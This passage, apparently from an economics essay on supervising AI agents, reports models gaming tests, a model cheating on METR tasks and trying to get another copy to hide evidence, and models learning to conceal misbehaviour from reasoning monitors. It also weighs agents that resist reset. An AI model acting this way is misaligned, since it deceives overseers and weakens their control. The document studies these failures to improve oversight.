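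Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a much larger advantage for targeting. They trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming and arithmetic problems. A basic test scored every answer, and the models had learned to pass it on some problems without solving them. At the start, these undeserved passes made up about a quarter of all answers. A thorough test could identify them, but the researchers limited it to about 30% of the passing answers. Like the principal who audits only successes, they did not use it on failing answers, because those already received a low score.

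Their method starts with the questions on which the fewest answers passed. If k of K answers to a question pass, training favours each passing answer with a strength of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(K·k))

With 16 answers, this value is 3.75 if only one passes and 0.25 if 15 pass. An undeserved pass therefore does the most harm when few answers pass, so that is when catching it helps most.

On the programming problems, this order of auditing reduced undeserved passes to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers audited the questions in random order, 36% to 52% of answers near the end of training were undeserved passes. Random auditing also used about twice as many thorough tests, because the testing budget was a share of all passing answers and more undeserved answers were passing.

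The size of the penalty mattered too. If all the passing answers to a question are undeserved and the audit marks them as failures, every answer has the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. Li and colleagues therefore set the score for an undeserved pass as far below the failing score as the passing score was above it. With a pass worth 3.5 and a failure 0.5, an undeserved pass received −2.5. Training then discourages undeserved passes instead of only ceasing to encourage them. Without the larger penalty, targeting was no better than random selection.

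The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues looked for answers likely to be overrated, while Li and colleagues looked for answers whose scores would most influence training. Li and colleagues also had a thorough test to check those answers, which they assume makes no systematic errors. A developer whose best check is another fallible reward model has less to gain from choosing carefully which answers to check.

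### What a check costs

On open-ended work, the most thorough check available is often review by a person. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well. When they used AI tools, they accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use the tools. Those tools are now out of date. Newer ones may need fewer corrections, but they also produce more work for each request, so the trial is weak evidence of how much effort it takes to check a job that an AI agent has worked on for hours.

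Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce input to production. Computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of having AI do a task. They expect the cost of verifying the result to fall much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. The set of tasks AI can do cheaply will then grow faster than the set people can afford to check. They suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because people could judge the results in seconds.

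They argue that competition makes this worse. A company that uses unchecked work gets the savings at once, while others bear part of the harm from its errors. Competent checkers may also become scarcer, because people learn to judge contracts by reading many of them as juniors, and companies automate that work first.

The paper's argument is theoretical and does not establish how fast either cost is changing, but its main claim is plausible for checks meant to find and correct errors. Suppose a check costs 10 and finds every failure. Finding each failure then costs 20 on average if half the results are failures, but 200 if only one in twenty is, which is twice what a success is worth in the worked example. People are also harder to keep attentive when there is little to find, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that the cost of motivating human checkers rises as AI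 errors become rarer.

Audits that deter poor work can be much cheaper, because the threat of a check also improves the tasks that nobody checks. Deterrence requires an agent with something to lose. A customer can use an audit to withhold the provider's fee, and a developer can use one to lower a training reward. But if a firm only corrects one entry in a finished list of 300, the other 299 don't improve.

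Sampling can still show whether the whole list is worth using. Suppose the AI agent in the contract review guessed 250 of the 300 entries and got 50 of them wrong. A random sample of ten entries would have an 84% chance of including at least one error. If the agent had read every file and made only three errors, that chance would be less than 10%. The firm can therefore usually distinguish neglect from careful work by checking ten entries, though it could not find all the errors that way.

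The sample is also informative enough to base pay on. Suppose the provider of the AI agent is paid only when an audited sample contains no errors. Careless work passes 15.7% of the time and careful work 90.3%. If care costs the provider 10, average pay for careful work has to be 10/(1 − 0.157/0.903) = 12.1 to make care worthwhile, and the client also has to cover the cost of the audits.

### Can other models do the checking?

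Using a model as the checker saves human time, but Catalini and colleagues call this a source of false confidence, because AI systems can share blind spots. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses 80% of the errors the first missed, 8% get past both, so the second check adds cost but catches few additional errors.

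*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) aims to make model-run audits cheaper by turning an AI agent's trace into a reusable ledger that a model can check against different policies. The paper warns that monitors can miss violations without any visible sign, so a clean ledger doesn't prove that the agent complied. It recommends that a person read the original trace before making a serious decision, which means the ledger saves the most human time when the stakes are low.

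A model that raises too many false alarms can also use up the time it was meant to save. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find that when people have to review whatever an AI system flags, its false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Partial investment in AI monitoring may therefore produce a backlog of flagged cases instead of deterrence.

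Suppose 20 of 1,000 finished jobs contain a serious fault. A model flags 90% of the faulty jobs and 5% of the others, which makes 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms. If staff have time to review only 30 flagged jobs, chosen at random, they find about 8 faults. Raising the detection rate to 100% would bring this to just under 9, while halving the false alarms would bring it to nearly 13.

Changing what the AI agent records can also make checking cheaper. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers put a deposit in escrow and promise that their AI agents will follow certain rules. If a program verifies a violation, the user who reported it receives the deposit. Many AI agents leave the evidence needed for verification scattered through ordinary conversation. When Hua and colleagues had agents record users' permissions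 and security-relevant actions in a fixed format, checks detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained them.

If such a check ran on every task at almost no cost, a provider in the worked example would need to risk only about 12.5, made up of a fee of 10 and a deposit of 2.5. But the promises have to be rules that a program can test, so such an escrow could cover an AI agent that deletes files without permission, but not one that opens a contract and misreads it.

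## Is it always better to judge the steps as well as the result?

Checking finished work can show that it is wrong, but often not how the AI agent produced it. The trace may show how, and under the informativeness principle such evidence should count. If the trace of the contract review records only 50 opened files, the firm knows without checking a single entry that the agent neglected the rest.

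METR (2026) shows how much it can matter to judge the steps as well as the result. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden method. In one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same software set-up.

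| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

Anyone who saw only the scores would arrive at the last figure, which is at least 24 times the first. METR considers none of the three robust. The first figure depends on having caught the cheating, and an attempt that cheated doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the task honestly. Excluding those attempts isn't neutral either, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

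A model also has more opportunities to do something unwanted during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for such tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

The informativeness principle is a good reason to look at the steps, but its proof assumes that the principal can commit in advance to how a signal will affect pay, and that the agent can't manipulate the signal. Several economists have studied what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

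### Advice from an expert who wants to look able

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies an expert whose only reward is the principal's opinion of the expert's ability. Its numerical example would fit a firm that asks a lawyer whether a contract contains a trap. Half of all contracts do. Half of all lawyers are good, but neither the firm nor the lawyer knows whether this lawyer is good. A good lawyer always suspects a trap when there is one, and does so half the time when there is none. A bad lawyer suspects a trap half the time in either case.

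Suppose the firm learns only whether the advice was right. The lawyer then does best to say what they think, and the advice is right 5/8 of the time. Right advice raises the firm's estimate that the lawyer is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and wrong advice lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper prints 2/5 for the second figure, but the two estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, have to average 1/2.)

Now suppose the firm also sees what the advice was. If lawyers still said what they thought, the firm would put the probability that this one is good at:

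| | The contract has a trap | The contract has no trap |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer reported a trap | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lawyer reported no trap | 0 | 1/2 |

Reporting no trap never makes the lawyer look better than reporting one, and it ruins the lawyer's reputation if a trap turns up. The lawyer will therefore report a trap whether or not they think there is one. The advice is then right only half the time, and the firm learns nothing about the lawyer's ability.

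The result depends on good lawyers being better at spotting traps but no better at recognising safe contracts. If they also recognised a safe contract at least three quarters of the time, lawyers would still give honest advice. The firm should then look at the advice, because it would learn more about the lawyer without making the advice worse.

Prat also finds that conformity gets more tempting when the principal is less likely to learn the consequences, because only the fear of being proved wrong discourages it. Because a missed clause in the contract review may come to light after a year or never, the firm would want to judge the steps, but the agent is also more likely to carry them out for show. Prat notes that the more than 30 countries with open-government codes all allow some short-term secrecy while a decision is under way.

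He also cites a comparison in which American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund investors choose managers after hearing them explain their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The lower returns fit the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

An expert can also conform to the principal's opinion. In a 1993 model by Canice Prendergast that Prat describes, an employee has some idea of what the manager already believes and shifts the report towards it. If pay doesn't depend on the report, the employee reports honestly but does as little work as possible.

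In training, a grader that reads a model's steps and scores how competent they look plays much the same role as Prat's firm. Training then favours the steps that the grader expects from a good model, even when they are wrong. This happens even if the model has no career to protect and doesn't care what anyone thinks of it. Unlike the firm, a developer can decide in advance to reward only correct answers. But if the grader is a language model, the steps may influence its score even when it is told to ignore them, so it is safer not to show them to it.

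### Threats that work better when the principal knows less

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making information about an agent's performance easier to get can weaken the agent's incentives, because the principal then finds it harder to commit to threats. Suppose, for example, that half of all workers are able. An able worker succeeds 90% of the time with care and 60% without it, while a weak worker succeeds 30% of the time with or without care. A worker values avoiding the effort of care at 10 and keeping the job at 40.

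If the firm sees only results, it has good reason to replace anyone who fails. When able workers are careful, only one failure in eight comes from an able worker, while a new recruit has a 50% chance of being able. Taking care lowers an able worker's risk of dismissal from 40% to 10%. This lower risk is worth 12 to the worker, which is enough to make them take care.

Now suppose the firm can see which workers are able. It will want to keep an able worker even after a failure. The worker knows this and takes less care, so their success rate falls from 90% to 60%. The firm still gains from keeping able workers, so whether it is worse off overall depends on whether that gain outweighs the loss from the extra failures.

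Zhu (2019) finds a related problem when only the principal sees the evidence from monitoring and nobody can verify the principal's report of it. Better monitoring can then lower the agent's productivity and leave the principal worse off.

Neither mechanism has an obvious counterpart in training. A training program applies whatever score it receives, and the model's behavior doesn't depend on an expectation of being excused. But both mechanisms could affect a provider. A customer who reads in the trace that a website was down may excuse a failed task and keep paying, which gives the provider less reason to build an AI agent that tries again later. And if the customer alone judges whether the steps were good enough, the provider may doubt that it will be paid for good work.

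### Traces written to please

A trace can also become less informative once someone rewards it. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), each agent has a natural action, which it would take if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can exaggerate. In their slides for *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik attribute gaming ability to skill at manipulation, willingness to cheat, and how much the agent gains by it. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

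Suppose a customer judges how thorough providers are by how thorough their traces look. A simple version of the problem is

a = η + s·b·γ

where

- a is how thorough the trace looks;
- η is how thorough the work really is;
- γ is the provider's skill at padding its traces;
- b is the weight that the customer puts on the trace;
- s is the stakes, meaning what the provider gains from a better impression.

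Let η and γ be independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The customer estimates η as b·a, and the best weight, given how much providers pad, satisfies

b = 1 / (1 + s²b²)

When s is 1, b is 0.68, and real thoroughness accounts for 68% of the variation between traces. When s is 2, b falls to 0.50 and the share falls to 50%.

Frankel and Kartik point out that showing agents' actions to more observers can make the actions less informative to those who already see them. In this example, the stakes double if a second customer with as much business to offer starts judging the same traces. The first customer's mean squared error then rises from 0.32 to 0.50, even though that customer lowers the weight it puts on the traces from 0.68 to 0.50 to allow for the extra padding.

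A customer who can commit to a weight in advance should choose a lower one than will seem right afterwards. The mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + s²b⁴

which at s = 1 is smallest when b is 0.59. The error is then 0.29 instead of 0.32, because providers pad less. At a weight of zero they wouldn't pad at all, and the trace would show exactly how thorough they were, but only to someone who had promised not to reward them for it.

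This mechanism carries over to a trained model more easily than the others. If the trace affects the training reward, training changes the trace as well as the work, whether or not the model has preferences.

Some parts of a trace are harder to pad than others. The software that runs an AI agent normally records its tool calls, so the agent can't just claim to have opened a file, although it can open one and ignore the contents. But the agent writes its reasoning itself, and it needs only a few tokens to claim that it read every clause.

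### Does control reduce effort?

The evidence that control can backfire comes from studies of people. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), an agent with 120 points chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. The principal could first impose a minimum. When the available minimum was 5, agents gave about 12 points on average if the principal imposed it and about 25 if the principal did not. When it was 20, they gave about 25 if it was imposed and about 27 if it was not.

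The low minimum was the most harmful because it discouraged agents while preventing very little selfishness. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the principal's decision as a sign of distrust. A later experiment reproduced the effect, but it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. Both experiments tested a required minimum, not the inspection of someone's steps, so they are only indirect evidence about traces.

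The effect also depends on goodwill that the agent can withdraw. A model trained on human writing might imitate an offended worker, but these experiments give no reason to think so. A minimum could also reduce a model's effort if the model treats it as the target. For example, a model told to check at least 20 files may aim for only 20. A firm can test for this by running the same job with and without the minimum.

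### Rewarding steps in training

A developer that trains a model on mathematics can score the final answer or each step. If the model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its solutions will be free of mistakes. When a solution goes wrong at step 12, scoring only the final answer discourages the eleven correct steps before it as much as the mistake. Scoring each step identifies the mistake, and also identifies solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

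In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared judging only the result with judging the steps as well, using primary-school maths word problems. Both approaches produced correct final answers about equally often, and judging only the result needed less human labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4% of those from their best method had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work.

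A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for judging steps on harder, competition-level problems. They trained one reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. However, they did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores, so it could not learn which kinds of step the reward model overrates.

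The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step rewards while working on its R1 model and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. They also warned that using a model to score the steps leads to reward hacking. They mainly rewarded final answers that a program could check.

Scoring steps also gives the checker more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, it will find fault with 33% of perfect 20-step solutions. And if every accepted step earns a point, the model can raise its score by adding easy steps, much as the model trained on medical rubrics did by mentioning easy items. Multiplying the step scores instead of adding them prevents this, but each false rejection then lowers the solution's score more.

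Step rewards therefore look most useful when people can agree on what a correct step is and a checker can recognise one reliably. The contract review only partly meets these conditions. A program can check that the AI agent opened each file and that every clause it quotes appears there, but not that it interpreted the clause correctly.

### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

A developer can also use the trace to watch the model while keeping some or all of it out of the training reward. OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, graders should penalise models that try to exploit their test environment, but automated graders should not see the models' step-by-step reasoning.

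Judging a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Researchers have found that penalising a model for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour can teach it to leave out the revealing part and misbehave anyway.

Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in 80% of those cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning can flag 8% of all attempts. If penalties reduce the mentions to 20% of cases without reducing the cheating, the monitor flags only 2%. The developer sees the flags fall by three quarters but can't tell whether the model is cheating less or mentioning it less.

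METR takes this problem seriously. It found some reassurance in the fact that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, partly because OpenAI had refrained from training against the written reasoning. If later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

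OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) aims to protect what it calls monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

Evidence from the reasoning is useful even if the model's score never depends on it. A developer who reads how a model found the hidden tests can hide them better, and rewarding results will then no longer favour that trick. The developer can also discard the affected attempts, or stop an AI agent before it does any damage. A customer might read the reasoning to find out why a job failed and still base the provider's fee on something else.

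Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader doesn't remove all the pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. A developer that trains several versions of a model and releases the one whose reasoning looks least alarming is still selecting for harmless-looking reasoning, although much more weakly than if it scored the reasoning in every attempt. METR says that testing the finished model can't rule out that training taught it to evade monitoring, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

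Developers can also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had read the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) in some training runs for its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But customers would have had no practical way to discover the mistake themselves, so whether a developer follows the rule is also a hidden action.

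### When is the result enough?

A principal can reasonably judge by results alone if they are easy to verify, arrive soon enough to affect payment, and reflect all the harm done. A mathematical proof that a program can check nearly meets these conditions. If the program accepts the proof and the statement it proves is the intended one, the steps the model took to find it add no evidence that it is correct. Ignoring those steps also leaves the model free to use a method that no grader would expect from a good mathematician. A customer who pays by the token may still want to examine the steps, because unnecessary ones add to the bill.

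For most work delegated to AI agents, the result is an imperfect measure of the work. Sol's submissions were quick and cheap to test, but a pass didn't always mean that it had solved the task. In the contract review, errors can take too long to appear. The firm could hold back part of the fee for a year or have a lawyer check a sample now. Either would make the result a better basis for payment without rewarding the appearance of diligence.

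Harm to outsiders is harder to deal with this way, because even a thorough check of the finished work may not reveal it. An AI agent could produce a perfect list of clauses after copying the suppliers' confidential files to a public website. The record of its actions would show the copying, and a monitor that reads the record during the job might stop it. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

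## What does an AI agent or its provider stand to lose?

The bonuses, fines and audits considered so far apply to one task at a time. An agent that expects more work later may also take care because it wants to keep the job, its reputation, or the money a court could order it to pay. A provider could lose all three, but it is much less clear that a model could.

### A job worth keeping

Suppose the agent in the worked example does one task after another for the same principal at a flat fee of w per task. Care costs it 10 each time. If it is careless, the principal catches it with probability q and never hires it again, so it earns nothing from then on. A careful agent always keeps the job. The agent values each unit of income from the next task at δ times a unit from the current one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

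Keeping the job and always taking care is then worth

V = (w − 10)/(1 − δ)

One careless task saves 10, but with probability q it costs the agent its future in the job, worth δV. The incentive constraint is therefore q·δV ≥ 10. Substituting for V gives the lowest fee that works, which economists call the no-shirking wage:

w = 10 + 10(1 − δ)/(δq)

The future of the job has to be worth at least 10/q to the agent, or 33.3 if q is 0.3. The part of the wage above 10 amounts to interest on this stake, at a rate of (1 − δ)/δ per task. The rate is 11% when δ = 0.9, which gives a wage of 13.7, and rises to 100% when δ = 0.5, which gives a wage of 43.3.

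A flat fee can therefore make an agent careful if the agent can lose later fees. When q is 0.3 and δ is above two thirds, the threat of dismissal costs the principal less than the outcome bonus, which averaged 26.7. But a principal who pays 43.3 keeps only 36.7, and would do better to pay nothing, accept careless work and keep 50.

| How the principal decides whom to dismiss | Wage at δ = 0.9 | Wage at δ = 0.5 |
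|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of carelessness, never dismisses a careful agent | 13.7 | 43.3 |
| Catches 10% of carelessness, never dismisses a careful agent | 21.1 | 110 |
| Dismisses after every failure | 20.4 | 50 |

The last rule doesn't require inspecting the agent's conduct. Carelessness raises the risk of dismissal by 30 percentage points, as under the first rule. The wage is higher because careful work also fails 20% of the time, so even a careful agent may lose the job, which makes the job worth less to it.

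Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, used this reasoning to explain why unemployment persists. In their model a worker does not shirk if

w ≥ rV_u + (r + b + q)·e/q

where e is the cost of effort, r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future, b is the rate at which workers lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, and V_u is the value of being out of work. With e = 10, V_u and b at zero, and r = (1 − δ)/δ, this is the wage derived above.

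If dismissed workers could immediately find equally good jobs, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and no wage would prevent shirking. Each firm therefore tries to pay more than the others. When all firms raise wages, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers something to lose if they are dismissed. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that full employment is impossible when employers cannot monitor effort perfectly. They also predict higher wages where shirking does more damage.

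### Working for a reputation

An agent in no danger of dismissal may still work hard to impress whoever might pay it next. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that the market for managers supplies much of the discipline that a contract would otherwise provide, because a manager's record affects later pay. Economists call this motive career concerns. Holmström modelled this motive in a paper circulated in 1982 and published in 1999, and found that, except in special cases, it works less well than Fama had argued.

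In Holmström's model, each result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows the agent's ability, not even the agent. Employers observe past results and pay what they expect the agent to produce. If ν is the variance of their uncertainty about ability and σ² is the variance of luck, one extra unit in the latest result raises their estimate of ability by

ν/(ν + σ²)

Employers know that the agent is trying to impress them, so they allow for the effort they expect when they judge its ability, and on average they judge it correctly. The agent still has to make the effort, because slacking would look like low ability.

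Suppose both variances start at 1, δ is 0.9, and the agent works indefinitely. An extra unit of effort in the first period adds 1.56 to the present value of the agent's later pay, but the employer gains only 1 from it, so a newcomer works too hard. After eight results, employers know the agent's ability better and an extra unit of effort adds only 0.56, so the agent works too little.

If ability keeps changing at random, employers never finish learning about it. When they always give the newest result half the weight, an extra unit of effort adds 0.82 to later pay, however long the agent has worked. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper but leaves its results qualitatively unchanged.

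A provider's ability also keeps changing as it releases new models, so customers have a continuing reason to watch its results. But careful work with one model builds trust in the next only if customers treat the old model's results as evidence about the new one, instead of judging each release from scratch.

### What can a model lose?

If the provider starts a copy of a model for a single task and then stops it, the copy has no next task, so δ is zero and no finite wage is high enough.

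An AI agent with its own account and memory lasts longer, and a customer can dismiss it by closing the account. But providers also replace models for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, such as the release of a better one. These replacements have the same effect as job losses unrelated to shirking in Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition. If there is a 10% chance of replacement after every task, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the no-shirking wage rises from 13.7 to 17.8.

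Even then, the formula applies only if the model acts as though later income mattered to it. Training does not reward that behavior when it scores each task separately, but it might when it scores a long series of tasks together, if careless work early in the series lowers the score later.

Dismissal can still improve the work by selection. Suppose half of the available models work carefully and half carelessly, and nothing can change how they work. After one failure, there is a 71% chance that the model is careless. The next task has a 59% chance of success if the principal keeps that model, and a 65% chance if the principal replaces it with one chosen at random. The principal has good reason to drop a model that fails, even if the model loses nothing by being dropped.

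Reputation can help in the same way, and it can form faster for a model than for a person because a failure by one copy is evidence about every other copy. But that evidence goes out of date when the provider changes the model behind a product's name. A company can also relaunch a badly rated AI agent under a new name. To keep their model simple, Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that dismissal carries no stigma, and this assumption holds for an AI agent that has been renamed.

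### Does an AI agent need a lasting identity?

Su, whose experiment on bonuses and computing budgets came up earlier, argues that an AI agent cannot sustain high effort unless it has a lasting identity. The argument rests on a theorem. In it, the principal pays a bonus B for each verified success and stops paying bonuses forever after a verified failure. Let u_H be what the agent earns per task, net of effort, if it is careful, and u_L what it earns if it is careless. A careful agent earns u_H every time, and a careless one earns u_L once and then nothing, so care is worthwhile if

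u_H/(1 − δ) ≥ u_L

Solving for δ, the agent has to give the future a weight of at least

δ* = (u_L − u_H)/u_L

or zero, if u_H is already the larger.

In the worked example, suppose the principal verifies every result and pays a bonus of 25. A careful agent then earns 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10 per task and a careless one earns 12.5, so the bonus alone is too small to make care worthwhile. By the theorem, a δ of 0.2 is enough to close this gap. Average pay would be 20 instead of 26.7.

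That threshold is too low, because the proof assumes that careless work always ends the relationship and careful work never does. Here, careful work fails 20% of the time and careless work succeeds half the time. Allowing for both, the constraint is

0.3 × δ × 10/(1 − 0.8δ) ≥ 2.5

which requires a δ of at least 0.5.

Su also overstates the theorem in one passage, claiming that an AI agent with no future cannot sustain high effort under imperfect checking, no matter how large the bonus. But δ* is zero once the bonus is large enough (33.3 in this example). A lasting identity lets the principal pay less, and is essential only when the principal can't or won't pay a bonus that large.

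Su's simulation provides no evidence for the theorem. Removing the AI agent's record of service changed the value produced per unit of cost by only 0.1%. In another test, valuing the future raised average effort from 0.492 to 0.503 without verification and from 0.529 to 0.555 with it, although the theorem implies that this effect should be larger when verification is weak. Su explains that the bonuses were already large enough on their own, and calls a test with weaker bonuses the most important next step. The experiment with real models did not test the theorem.

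There is also a serious objection to making the theorem's assumptions true. Su acknowledges that an AI agent that values continued operation loses something when it is shut down, and that a capable one may learn to protect itself. The no-shirking wage shows roughly how strong this motive has to be. The future of the job must be worth 10/q, which is 33.3 if the principal catches 30% of carelessness and 100 if the principal catches 10%. An AI agent that acted on such a stake would give up as much as that amount to avoid certain dismissal, for example to hide a failure. So the weaker the supervision, the more the AI agent has to value its own survival for the threat of dismissal to work.

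Su proposes to limit the danger by giving new AI agents little authority, checking their work through several independent channels, and letting the principal reset them at any time. These measures would limit the damage, and most are sensible anyway. But making an AI agent easy to reset does not reduce its motive to prevent a reset.

### Customers who can leave at any time

Threatening the provider with lost business is safer than threatening the agent, because the provider already has a business to protect. Losing a customer can also hurt a provider more than losing a job hurts a worker who is soon rehired. The worker can hold only one job at a time, so the new job replaces the old one, but a provider with spare computing capacity could have served both the old customer and the new one.

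When computing is scarce, the next customer in the queue replaces one who leaves. Suppose a provider at full capacity has a 50% chance of replacing a lost customer immediately and otherwise never does. With q at 0.3 and δ at 0.9, the fee has to rise from 13.7 to 17.4. If the chance of replacement is 90%, the fee has to be 47.0.

The threat also weakens towards the end of a contract. If both sides know which task will be the last, the provider has nothing further to lose on that one. At a fee of 15, it would neglect the last six tasks. At 13.7, it would neglect every task, however long the contract, because that fee is only just high enough to prevent neglect when there is no known last task.

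Leaving can even make matters worse when the provider's pay depends on results, as Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*. In their setup, the provider secretly sends each task to an expensive model or a cheap one, and the customer can leave after any task for any reason.

Some customers need only one success, such as one proof or one repaired program. If such a customer pays per success and leaves after the first, the provider collects exactly one fee, whichever model it uses. In the worked example, careful work takes 1.25 attempts on average and costs the provider 12.5, while careless work takes two attempts and costs nothing. No fee per success, however large, makes care worthwhile. Velasevic and colleagues find that this problem would arise with Claude Opus 4.1 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of programming tasks, where Opus cost 3.36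 times as much as Sonnet but succeeded only 1.22 times as often.

A contract under which the customer pays only if every task succeeds has the lowest expected pay for a fixed number of tasks. But a customer who leaves after the first failure never owes anything, so the provider again prefers the cheap model.

*Anytime Contracts* bases payment on the whole record up to when the customer leaves. In its worked example, a task succeeds with probability 0.8 under careful work and 0.5 under careless work. The calculation starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for each success and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each failure. The result is the probability of that record under careless work divided by its probability under careful work. If the result is at most 1, the customer pays a fixed sum, and otherwise nothing. The provider therefore needs about two successes for every failure to be paid.

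The sum has to make care worthwhile whatever rule the customer uses for leaving. For each rule, the required sum is

(extra cost of care)/(difference between the two distributions of records)

where the difference is the largest gap between careful and careless work in the probability of any set of records. The contract uses the highest sum that any rule requires. Suppose the customer can leave after one task or two:

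| When the customer leaves | Average extra cost of care | Difference between records | Sum required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always after one task | 10 | 0.30 | 33.3 |
| After a first success, otherwise after two tasks | 12 | 0.30 | 40.0 |
| After a first failure, otherwise after two tasks | 18 | 0.39 | 46.2 |
| Always after two tasks | 20 | 0.39 | 51.3 |

The customer therefore has to promise 51.3. Even so, a careful provider goes unpaid 36% of the time if the customer stays for both tasks. The customer can reduce this risk by accepting weaker records, but then has to promise a larger sum.

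This calculation requires the customer to know how often each model succeeds. Velasevic and colleagues also give a version that needs only a promised success rate and the results. The customer keeps a running score that rises after failures and falls after successes, and withholds payment if the score passes a limit. The customer can set the limit so that a provider that keeps its promise has at most, say, a 5% chance of losing its pay, no matter when the customer leaves. The sum needed to make the provider choose the better model still depends on the models' costs and success rates.

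The contract is less practical for long subscriptions. The promised sum has to exceed the total extra cost of care, so for 100 tasks it would be more than 1,000, and all of it would depend on one final test. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that the customer has the bargaining power to set the terms, and they leave out the rest of the market, including any damage to the provider's reputation. Their contract is most useful when the provider can't tell why customers leave. If customers leave mainly because they have caught carelessness, an ordinary fee with a good margin may be enough.

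### When the party at fault cannot pay

Customers punish only harm they notice and care about. If an AI agent publishes a supplier's confidential files, the customer may still be satisfied with the work. The supplier has no contract with the agent's provider to end, but it can sue.

The threat of liability makes people more or less careful depending on how much they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000.

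Suppose an AI agent could do 1,000 worth of harm to outsiders, and its provider can reduce the probability from 5% to 1% by spending 10 on care. Care is worthwhile because it prevents 40 of harm on average. Under strict liability, the provider pays for harm however careful it was. If its assets, A, are less than 1,000, it can pay only A, so care saves it 0.04·A on average. It therefore takes care only if A is at least 250. Under a negligence rule, a careful provider pays nothing, so care saves it 0.05·A on average and assets of 200 are enough. Shavell proves more generally that injurers with limited assets start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

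Poor injurers also take on too much risky work. A careless provider with assets of 100 expects to pay only 5 per task for harm that averages 50, so it will offer a service even if the service is worth only 6 to it. The negligence rule does not prevent this, because a provider this poor prefers to be negligent.

These figures assume that every victim sues and wins. If only one in four does, even a provider that can pay the full 1,000 barely gains from taking care under strict liability. A provider can also limit what it owes by contract. If its terms cap liability at 100, even a rich provider has no more reason to protect the customer than a company with assets of 100. But the cap does not normally bind outsiders, because they never agreed to it.

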